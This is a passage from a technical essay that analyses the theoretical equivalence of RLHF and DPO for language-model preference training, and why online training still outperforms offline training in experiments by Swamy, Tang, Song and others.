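Reward modelling already determines the policy's log probabilities, and reinforcement learning only exponentiates them. Statisticians call this principle the invariance of maximum likelihood to reparameterisation. If a coin lands heads 7 times out of 10, estimating the probability of heads as 0.7 is equivalent to estimating the log odds as 0.85.

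None of the five steps depends on how many comparisons there are, which completions they cover or whether the raters were right. The theorem guarantees that the two methods agree, even with only ten careless comparisons, but not that the policy they agree on is good.

Two training runs can end at different policies even when their sets of optima are equal, as in the earlier case where no comparison included the longer answer. If one completion wins every comparison with another and the model can keep widening the gap between them, both sets are empty, so the theorem holds trivially and is of no use.

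Swamy and colleagues introduce the two methods as different ways of minimising the sum of the misfit to the comparisons and the regulariser. The theorem does not show this, and the claim is false if taken literally. Suppose a prompt has two completions and raters prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time. Direct fitting and RLHF both give the better completion a probability of 73 per cent. Minimising the sum, which here is the misfit minus the entropy, gives it only 62 per cent, because the entropy term favours probabilities closer to 50 per cent. RLHF avoids this because it fits the reward first and uses the entropy bonus only to convert that reward into a policy.

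### Bringing back the reference policy

Theorem 2.3 restores the KL penalty and compares DPO with RLHF, both with $\beta=1$. It keeps the condition $\mathcal R=\mathcal R(\Pi)$ and adds a realizability assumption. Under this assumption, $\Pi$ contains every policy that fits the comparisons best among all possible policies, whether fit is measured without a reference or with the DPO loss.

The proof first extends the lemma to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which finds the member of $\Pi$ closest to the normalised product $\pi^*_r\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The comparisons constrain differences in $\log\pi$ when there is no reference, and differences in $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in DPO. So if $\hat\pi$ is a best fit without a reference, multiplying it by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and normalising gives a best fit for DPO. This policy is also RLHF's target, and it is in $\Pi$ by assumption,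 so both methods reach it.

In the Moon example the multiplication looks like this.

| Completion | Best fit without a reference | Reference | Product | Product ÷ 0.251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.179 |
| "No" | 0.245 | 0.3 | 0.073 | 0.292 |
| "No, it is a satellite" | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.529 |

The last column is the policy that DPO and RLHF reached in the earlier calculation. The proof by Swamy and colleagues omits the division and writes the log probability under the DPO policy as the sum of the other two log probabilities. Here that sum is too low by 1.38 for every completion. The missing constant varies between prompts but is the same for all completions of a given prompt. The normalisation in the extended lemma accounts for it, so the conclusion still holds.

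The realizability assumption matters more. The reward class contains log probabilities and does not depend on the reference policy. Adding $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to one of these rewards can therefore give a policy that the network cannot represent, and subtracting it from the log probability of a policy in $\Pi$ can give a reward outside $\mathcal R(\Pi)$.

Suppose a prompt has two completions, A and B, and $\Pi$ contains every policy that gives A between 10 and 90 per cent. Under any reward in $\mathcal R(\Pi)$, the gap between A and B is at most $\log 9=2.20$. The reference policy gives A 20 per cent, and raters prefer A with a true reward gap of 3. The best reward in the class has a gap of 2.20, which multiplies A's odds by 9, from 0.25 to 2.25, so RLHF gives A 69 per cent. DPO can fit the gap of 3 exactly, because multiplying the odds by about 20 gives A 83 per cent, which is within the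 class. The classes are equal, the data are the same and both optimisations are exact, but the policies differ. Without a reference policy, both methods would give A 90 per cent with the same data and class.

Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the reward class relative to the reference:

$$\mathcal F_\Pi=\Big\{\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}:\pi\in\Pi\Big\}.$$

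Their Proposition 6 is that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the explicit reward class equals $\mathcal F_\Pi$, ignoring constants for each prompt. Neither the true reward nor the optimal policy has to be in its class. The reward model and DPO now fit the same functions to the same data, so they find the same reward, $\beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Put that reward into the RLHF objective and the reference cancels:

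$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The maximum is at $\hat\pi$, which is in $\Pi$ because DPO optimises over $\Pi$. In the example with A and B, gaps in $\mathcal F_\Pi$ range from $-0.81$ to 3.58. The reward model can now fit the true gap of 3, so RLHF also ends at 83 per cent. A true gap of 4 would be outside this range, and both methods would stop at 90 per cent instead of the correct 93.

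Shi and colleagues state Proposition 6 for unlimited data and write as if the best reward were unique. Neither restriction is needed, because the algebra works for every optimum on any finite dataset. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the proposition reduces to Theorem 2.2. It is therefore the cleaner general result, although it requires a reward network that can express exactly the ratios between the trained policy and the reference.

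### What each assumption does

| Assumption | Role in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and policy classes match, up to a constant for each prompt | Both fits search the same functions | The fits have different optima |
| Both stages of RLHF, and direct fitting, reach an exact optimum | The fitted reward belongs to a fitted policy, and reinforcement learning closes the whole distance to it | The result depends on where training stops |
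| Both fits use the Bradley-Terry loss | They maximise the same function | Direct fitting with IPO, for example, has a different optimum |
| Both fits use the same comparisons | As above | Extra comparisons give the reward model a different optimum |
| Both methods use the same reference and $\beta$ | Reinforcement learning exactly reverses the step from policy to reward | Halving the entropy weight turns (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) into (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) |
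| The reference gives every completion a nonzero probability | Every policy with nonzero probabilities has a finite implicit reward | Direct fitting can reach policies that RLHF cannot |
| The best unrestricted policies are in $\Pi$ (Theorem 2.3 only) | Multiplying by the reference stays inside the class | RLHF gives 69 per cent and DPO 83 |

As in the earlier result by Azar and colleagues, the theorem uses the Bradley-Terry model only as a loss function, and raters' choices need not follow it. The theorem would also hold for any other loss that depends only on differences in reward, provided both methods used it.

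Reinforcement learning also has to train on every prompt where the policies are meant to agree. Step 4 makes the average distance over the training prompts zero, but the policies can still differ on other prompts. In a large network, the shared weights will constrain the policy on those prompts to some extent, but the proof doesn't use this fact and guarantees nothing about them.

These theorems assume that RLHF and DPO learn from the same data. This resolves the conflict with Yang and colleagues, whose extra condition on the RLHF optimum appears in none of the theorems. Yang and colleagues give RLHF the true reward but describe DPO as pushing the probability of the preferred completion towards 100 per cent, which is right only if that completion wins every comparison. In the earlier case, where the reference policy gives the better completion a probability of 10 per cent and the reward gap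 is 1, the worse completion wins 27 per cent of comparisons. If the training data includes those wins, DPO stops at 23 per cent, as RLHF does. If the data omits them, DPO goes to 100 per cent, and so does RLHF with a reward model fitted exactly to the same data.

Another apparent counterexample violates the assumption that the reference policy gives every completion a nonzero probability. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that every RLHF solution also minimises the DPO loss, and argued that the reverse is false. In their example, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the first completion beats the second in the only comparison. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, because the comparison doesn't constrain the third completion's probability. RLHF can't produce this policy, because no finite reward can raise that probability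 above zero when it is zero in the reference policy.

The example depends on the reference policy giving the third completion a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax over finite logits never does. If the reference is instead (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), with $\beta=1$, RLHF reaches the same policy when the reward model scores the third completion 5.4 above the first, and nothing in the data rules out that score.

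Xu and colleagues were still right to worry about responses that nobody compared. They trained small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the comparisons covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues credit PPO's explicit KL penalty, but DPO has the same penalty built into its loss, and exact RLHF would also raise the probability of an uncovered response if its reward were high enough. The difference must come from the scores that the two networks happened to give uncovered responses, or from optimisation that stopped before reaching the optimum.

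### Does an ordinary reward model qualify?

Taken literally, the condition $\mathcal R=\mathcal R(\Pi)$ does not hold for an ordinary reward model. The exponentials of the rewards in $\mathcal R(\Pi)$ are probabilities, so they sum to 1 for every prompt. The outputs of a scalar head, the final layer that produces a single score, don't have to meet this constraint. It can give the three Moon answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which cannot be any policy's log probabilities because their exponentials sum to 11.1.

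A constant shift repairs this. Since $\log 11.1=2.41$, subtract 2.41 from each reward:

$$(0,\,1,\,2)\;\to\;(-2.41,\,-1.41,\,-0.41).$$

The exponentials are now 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which sum to 1. Each prompt needs its own constant, but the reward model does not have to compute it, because neither stage of RLHF depends on it. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the constant can be chosen freely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) adapts the DPO paper's uniqueness proof to the case without a reference policy, showing that each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\alpha\log\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the entropy bonus.

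The shift gives any one reward the form of a policy's log probabilities, but the network must still be able to represent that policy. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues build the reward model from the policy's network in the usual way, and call this a relatively faithful implementation of the setting where the reward and policy classes match. Sharing a network makes the two classes similar but not necessarily equal.

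Part of the reason is the number of possible completions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) treats a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for every prompt-completion pair. A policy with $d$ weights can reach only a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is tiny compared with the number of possible texts. A reward network with $d$ weights has the same limit, and there is no particular reason for the two surfaces to coincide.

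The smallest example needs one weight on each side. Let a reward model give 0 for "Yes", $w$ for "No" and $2w$ for the longer answer. Let a policy use a single weight $\theta$ as the logit for starting with "No" instead of "Yes", and again as the logit for adding the explanation instead of stopping. With $s=\sigma(\theta)$, its probabilities are

$$\big(1-s,\;\; s(1-s),\;\; s^2\big).$$

This policy can never make "No" more likely than "Yes", because $s(1-s)$ is always smaller than $1-s$. The reward model can rank "No" above "Yes" with any positive $w$. The two classes have no reward in common, even after constant shifts, because a match would require $\theta=\log\sigma(\theta)$, which has no solution.

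Suppose raters compare only "Yes" and "No", and choose "No" 73 per cent of the time. The reward model fits this exactly with $w=1$, and reinforcement learning within the policy class then gives the longer answer 71 per cent of the time. Direct fitting can bring "No" closer to "Yes" only by increasing $s$, so it increases $s$ without limit, and the probability of the longer answer approaches 100 per cent even though nobody rated that answer. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, both methods give the longer answer about 71 per cent of the time. How much a mismatch between classes matters therefore depends on the data.

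If each decision gets its own weight, the classes match. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reward model then needs weights of 1 and 1, while the policy needs 2.31 and 1. The policy's first weight is larger because "No" can lead to two answers, so its logit has to reflect the value of both, which is $\log(e^1+e^2)=2.31$. Shi and colleagues make the same point for real language models. A reward model only has to approximate the reward of the finished text, but a policy also has to encode the soft value of everything that could follow each token.

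*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) generalizes this. A function that scores whole texts defines a distribution over them, but computing the next token's exact probability requires summing over all continuations. A model that generates token by token replaces that sum with a learned estimate. Even if the policy and the reward model share every layer but the last, the policy may not be able to represent the sum for every reward that the scalar head can express.

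Even when the policy and reward classes match perfectly, going from a reward to its policy can be harder than the reverse, because it requires solving a reinforcement learning problem rather than just taking a logarithm. Swamy and colleagues base their explanation of why RLHF works better in practice on this asymmetry, and prove a variant of Theorem 2.2 for rewards restricted to a simple subset.

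### Imitating the chosen answers

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, independently described RLHF in a similar way, as a forward KL fit followed by a reverse KL projection. But they treat the data differently, taking the answers that raters chose as demonstrations, and argue that RLHF imitates the distribution of those answers. If they are right, SFT on the chosen answers should end at the same policy.

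They start with a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ and fit the reward by maximum likelihood on the chosen answers. For each one, the loss is

$$-r(x,y_w)+\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The sum covers every possible completion, so the derivation replaces the reference with a distribution that gives probability one half each to the chosen and rejected answers. The loss then becomes the usual reward-model loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, minus a constant. Finally, reinforcement learning moves the trained policy towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by minimizing reverse KL.

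The argument fails at the substitution because the half-and-half reference is different for every comparison, while the reinforcement learning stage uses the ordinary reference policy. So the reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss does not, in general, make $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ equal to the distribution of chosen answers.

The Moon example shows the size of the gap. The reference policy gives the three answers probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and raters assign them rewards 0, 1 and 2. The raters choose between pairs of answers drawn from this policy, picking at random when the two are identical. The chosen answers then have the distribution (0.355, 0.342, 0.304), so SFT on them leaves "Yes" as the most likely answer. RLHF on the same comparisons, with $\beta=1$, gives (0.179, 0.292, 0.529).

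Xiao and colleagues expect SFT and RLHF to share an optimum in theory, given full coverage and unlimited computation, and attribute the difference in practice to the direction of the KL divergence. In this example, coverage is complete, optimisation is exact and the policy class is unrestricted, so the direction of the divergence makes no difference, yet the two policies still differ greatly. Choosing the better of two samples can at most double an answer's probability. RLHF has no such limit, and here it multiplies the probability of the longer answer by 2.6. A smaller $\beta$ would increase that factor.

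## Controlled tests of why online training still wins

Before Swamy and colleagues proved their theorems in 2025, several groups had compared online and offline training on real models, and online training had usually performed better. If the theorems described real training, training with a reward model would bring no benefit.

### The comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and programming. For dialogue, they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42 per cent of the time and the DPO model's 30 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2 per cent of the test problems after SFT, 22.4 per cent after PPO and none after DPO.

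The programming result has little bearing on claim A. PPO's reward came from running each new program on test cases, so every sample gave new information about correctness, while DPO had only a fixed set of right and wrong programs. The dialogue result is closer to the setting of the theorems, but it compares two algorithms as well as two sources of data, and PPO's performance depends heavily on how it is configured. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, PPO with small batches cut the pass rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the training signal, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one raised it to 44.4 per cent. Updating the reference policy also changes the objective, because the KL penalty is no longer measured against a fixed policy.

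Xu and colleagues also found that DPO's results depend heavily on where its data come from. After SFT on unrelated data, DPO on a safety dataset produced a model that gave safe answers 55.4 per cent of the time. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8 per cent. Two rounds of DPO on the model's own fresh responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.7 per cent. PPO did about as well on safety and gave more helpful answers.

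Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training so that the algorithms would not differ. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model as ground truth in place of human ratings. Offline policies learned directly from pairs labeled by this model, while online policies learned from their own samples, labeled by a smaller preference model fitted to the same pairs. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at any given KL divergence from the SFT policy.

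Tang and colleagues then tried to close the gap. In their most revealing test, they saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained an offline policy on those pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, but shuffling them removed most of the online advantage, except perhaps on a dataset of chatbot conversations. An exact optimiser would reach the same minimum in either order, so the difference must come from the path that training takes.

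Offline training barely improved on SFT when both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, even though that policy was far better than the SFT policy. It worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT policy, where training starts. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

The online policies produced better responses than the offline policies, even though their implicit rewards did no better than chance at picking the preferred response in the dataset's pairs. The offline policies' implicit rewards picked it in 60 to 70 per cent of pairs. The separate preference models were more accurate than either, at 70 to 90 per cent. These models take both responses as input together, so they can represent circular preferences, which no implicit reward can. The reward and policy classes therefore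 differed, so the equivalence theorems do not cover this experiment.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh samples helped most when the best responses were improbable under the reference policy. If the reference policy already gave good responses high probability, offline supervised training could be enough. They also found a separate benefit from losses that lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO and PPO do.

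Tajwar and colleagues assume that all the methods they compare would find the same policy with full data coverage and unlimited computation. But one of those methods is SFT on the preferred responses, which has a different optimum, as the Moon example showed. Some of that method's shortfall may therefore come from this difference.

### What coverage explains

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, looked for a theoretical reason for the gap. They measured how well the reference policy covers another policy $\pi$ by the largest ratio between their probabilities:

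$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

Global coverage means that a single constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ works for every policy. Local coverage needs a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger and can be much smaller. Let $\epsilon$ be the mean squared error of the fitted reward on completions sampled from the reference policy. Song and colleagues proved that

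$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big).$$

Local coverage is enough for RLHF under the assumption that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The RLHF policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the RLHF objective. Moving away from the reference can gain at most $2R'$ in reward, so the KL penalty cannot exceed $2R'$, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $2R'/\beta$.

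DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can be very large for a completion that is missing from the data. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability almost evenly between two answers and gives a third answer one chance in a million. All three have a true reward of 0 and $\beta=1$, so the reference policy is already optimal. If DPO underestimates the rewards of the first two answers by 0.1, their probabilities fall to about 45.2 per cent each, leaving 9.5 per cent for the third. The mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is about 0.01, but the KL divergence from that policy is about 1.0. If the reference policy gave the third answer a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. An explicit reward model with scores between $-1$ and 1 could raise the third answer's probability to at most 7.4 in a million.

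This result depends entirely on the bound on the scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way with an unbounded reward model. They also show that DPO would have RLHF's guarantee if it were restricted to policies within the same KL divergence. The result does not contradict the equivalence theorems, because it compares bounded explicit rewards with unbounded implicit rewards, which are different classes. Assuming a bound is reasonable in practice, where developers often clip or normalise reward scores.

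Song and colleagues turned this analysis into a method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the model's own samples, without preference labels. On a task of summarising forum posts, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent. It also cut the smaller model's KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. Better control of the KL divergence therefore helps, but HyPO still fell short of published PPO results on the task.

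### One loss for both routes

Swamy and colleagues used the same task and the same family of open models, Pythia, and tried to leave only one difference between online and offline training. They first ran SFT on 117,000 posts with human summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways.

1. Offline training applied the DPO loss directly to the comparisons.
2. Online training began by fitting an explicit reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Training on these pairs used the DPO loss with the same settings.

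GPT-4o compared the results with human summaries of 600 other posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

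Extra training steps do not explain the gap. Online DPO from the SFT policy takes as many steps as one pass of offline DPO, but scores 6.4 points higher for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Online DPO from the offline policy takes as many steps in total as two offline passes, but scores 7.1 points higher for the smaller model. To check the GPT-4o results, Swamy and colleagues also scored policies by how poorly they fit the human comparisons plus their KL divergence from the reference. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy by that measure too.

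They conclude that the results contradict the theory. But online DPO is not quite the second stage of RLHF, for two reasons.

The ranking discards the size of the reward differences. The best of the 25 summaries always beats the worst, so the exact optimum would drive the worst summary's probability to zero for any $\beta$, as in the earlier case where one completion always wins. Human raters are less consistent, so the offline targets are less extreme. Even with perfect optimisation, online DPO would therefore favour high-scoring summaries more strongly than the soft-optimal policy does.

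The other difference is that the runs starting from offline DPO use the offline policy as their new reference, so they apply the reward a second time. In the Moon example, this raised the average reward from 1.35 to 1.76 without any new information. These runs would therefore improve somewhat even if the implicit and explicit rewards were identical. The run with two offline passes does not control for this, because offline DPO keeps the SFT policy as its reference. Swamy and colleagues also found that the offline policy's win rate rose when they sampled several of its summaries and kept the one with the highest implicit reward, although selecting with an explicit reward model worked better.

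### Five explanations that fall short

**New information from samples.** Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is essential. Swamy and colleagues reply that, by the data-processing inequality, samples labeled by the reward model add no information about the raters. This theoretical argument leaves open whether samples make the optimum easier to find. The samples don't seem to have to come from the latest version of the policy, because online training still won when Swamy and colleagues drew all the samples for each round before it began.

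**Weak regularisation.** Swamy and colleagues accept that poor control of the KL divergence contributes to the gap between online and offline training, but doubt that it explains the whole gap. They note that HyPO does not catch up with PPO, and that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online training also does better on tasks where staying near the reference matters little. They add that their own online and offline runs use the same regulariser. This last point is weak, because DPO restrains the policy only through the completions in its training pairs. When the policy generates those pairs itself, the same loss restrains it on the completions it is most likely to produce, which is the advantage Song and colleagues described.

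**Easier optimisation.** Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku helps even when the original clues already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training, with new samples and reward-model labels for each. The win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the larger, so more redundant data does little at this point. But the original 93,000 sampled pairs may already have supplied most of the benefit, and the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that optimisation matters.

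The best public reward models are trained on responses from many sources, so explicit reward models may simply make better use of varied data. The human comparisons in the summarisation dataset also involve summaries from many models. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. If variety explained the gap between online and offline training, the gap should shrink on this dataset.

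| Training, 1.4 billion parameters | Human comparisons | Narrow data |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 65.2 |

Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last row, where online training still adds 8.4 points to the offline policy. But when both methods start from SFT, the gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.0. They find this unsurprising, since online training then only relabels samples from the SFT policy, with a reward model in place of GPT-4o. The result still matters because most of the like-for-like advantage disappeared once the offline data came from the starting policy, which agrees with what Tang and colleagues found about data from the SFT policy. The remaining advantage comes from the run that also changed its reference policy, and no experiment separates the effect of that change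 from the effect of the reward model.

Explicit reward models may generalise better, meaning they are more accurate on responses unlike those in the training data. Swamy and colleagues tested three kinds of reward on human comparisons held out from training. The scores are the likelihood each model gave to the raters' choices, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
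|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit reward without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implicit reward from DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

These likelihoods depend on the scale of the rewards as well as on how well the rewards rank responses. For the same ranking, a reward gap of 2 gives the preferred response a probability of 88 per cent, while a gap of 0.2 gives it 55 per cent. The implicit rewards include small scaling factors, which may keep their likelihoods close to 50 per cent.

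Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because only the ranking counts. It draws N summaries and keeps the one with the highest reward. With N as high as 25, the three kinds of reward came out in the same order as in the table, so the explicit reward model ranks summaries better. But the reward model's learning rate was ten times DPO's and its batches were half the size, so its training took more and larger steps. Swamy and colleagues chose DPO's lower rate because it gave better DPO policies, which does not mean it gave the best implicit rewards.

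They consider this explanation incomplete but do not reject it. The explicit reward model was already better on comparisons like those in its training data, and better generalisation to unfamiliar responses cannot explain that.

### Simple rewards and the policies they lead to

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which exists when judging an answer to a task is simpler than producing one. For example, a completed Sudoku can be checked by looking for repeated digits, while solving one takes search. They propose that summarisation also has this gap. On their account, the gap lets a network learn a simple explicit reward from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline training has to search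 all the policies the network can represent, which takes more data.

Their Theorem 3.1 makes part of this precise. Let $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$ be any subset of the reward class, and let $\pi^*_r$ again be the unrestricted soft-optimal policy for a reward $r$, without a reference policy. The corresponding set of policies is

$$\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})=\Big\{\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_r):r\in\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}\Big\}.$$

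If $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*_r$ for every reward $r$ in $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$, then fitting a reward from $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$ and running reinforcement learning on it gives the same result as directly fitting a policy restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})$.

The proof can be short. The log probabilities of $\pi^*_r$ differ from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, so the policy fits the data exactly as well as the reward does. The optimal policy for the best-fitting reward in the subset is therefore the best-fitting policy in $\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})$, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces it. An earlier version of the paper also assumes that the log probabilities of the fitted policy lie in $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$. This only needs to hold up to a constant for each prompt, which follows from the definition.

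The Moon example shows how such a restriction can save data. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose 100 raters compare "No" with "Yes" and 73 prefer "No", but only four compare the longer answer with "No", and they split two to two. If the reward class has a free number for each answer, the best fit gives "No" and the longer answer equal rewards. If the class is restricted to rewards of 0, $w$ and $2w$, all 104 comparisons can be used to estimate $w$.

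| | "Yes" | "No" | "No, it is a satellite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal policy for the true reward | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Free reward for each answer | 0.156 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Simple reward, $w=0.95$ | 0.097 | 0.252 | 0.651 |

By Theorem 3.1, direct fitting would also give the last row if it were restricted to policies proportional to $(1,e^w,e^{2w})$. The improvement therefore comes from the restriction, and reinforcement learning is one way to impose it. If the true rewards were 0, 1 and 1, the same restriction would make the result worse.

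The theorem holds for any subset, simple or not, so it does not show that a real reward model ends up among simple functions or that the raters' true reward is close to a simple function. Those claims about networks and tasks need evidence.

Swamy and colleagues describe the difference using learning theory's distinction between proper and improper learners. A proper learner picks its answer from the class known to contain the target, while an improper learner searches a larger class, which can save computation but may require more data. On their account, offline training is improper because it searches all of $\Pi$, and RLHF is the most convenient known way to search only $\Pi(\mathcal R_{\text{sim}})$.

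### Why matching classes can differ in difficulty

An obvious objection is that if the reward and policy classes match, neither should be easier to learn. They contain equally many functions, and the standard bounds on how much data a learner needs depend on the size of the class. Ng and Russell's argument for learning rewards avoided this problem by using a much smaller class of rewards.

Swamy and colleagues answer that the size of the function class is a poor guide to how neural networks learn. A large network can represent very complicated functions, but training tends to find simple ones first, often from little data. Researchers disagree about why. One possible reason is that gradient descent is biased towards solutions with small weights. Another is that networks tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones.

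A simple reward function can have a complicated optimal policy. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A learner may be able to infer the reward just from seeing that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing walls, but to learn a policy directly, it needs to know which way to turn in every cell. The reward determines all those turns, but working them out requires planning. Similarly, a language model's logits have to account for everything that might follow each token, and DPO fits those logits directly.

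Swamy and colleagues relate this to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because P versus NP is about computing time and their explanation is about data. The optimal policy for a simple reward has a short description: the reward plus an instruction to optimise it. A learner with unlimited computing time could search through such descriptions and find the policy with no more comparisons than it would need to find the reward. The claimed advantage therefore depends on the simple reward being easy for gradient descent to find and the corresponding logits being hard. Razin and colleagues have since challenged this reasoning.

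To test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model in best-of-N sampling. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. For a policy with 1.4 billion, larger reward models gave no clear improvement. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries. A simple reward would explain these results, but so might other factors. Noise in the human comparisons could limit large and small reward models equally. The 25 samples may also have been too similar for a better reward model to make much difference, because the low sampling temperature favoured the most probable tokens.

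### Taking the gap away

The hypothesis predicts that online training will lose its advantage if judging an answer is as complicated as producing one. The other explanations do not obviously predict this. Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

One test made the policy simpler by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. If a completion were a single token, a softmax would convert rewards directly into the optimal policy, with no need to plan ahead. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners and judged the results on 6,000 posts. SFT won 6.3 per cent of comparisons, offline DPO won 21.9 per cent, and online DPO starting from the offline policy won 23.2 per cent. Online DPO's 1.3-point advantage over offline DPO is far smaller than its 9.6-point advantage for ordinary summaries.

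The prediction was correct, but shortening the summaries changes more than the difficulty of writing them. Shorter summaries have far fewer possible completions, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and Song and colleagues' theory also predicts a smaller gap. Online training may also have less to learn from, because if most of the 25 samples for a post are the same two words, the best and worst will often be nearly identical.

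The other test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. The model never sees the reference, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post and could write a perfect summary by copying it. Judging would then be about as hard as writing. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO starting from the offline policy scored 0.352, and two passes of offline DPO scored 0.358.

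This result also agrees with the prediction, but the test has a basic weakness. A reward model has no access to the wording of an unseen summary, so at best it can learn which words people are likely to use. If it learned little, online training on its scores would not help under any of the explanations. Swamy and colleagues do not report the reward model's accuracy on this task, so the result does not distinguish a complicated reward from one the model could not learn.

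A stronger test would hold fixed the posts, summary length and source of the samples, and vary only the complexity of a reward that the model can learn. For example, one reward could follow a short rule and another a long list of exceptions, with equally accurate reward models for both. If the online advantage shrank as the rule became more complicated, coverage and data from the starting policy could not easily explain the change.

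### How far one summarisation task can go

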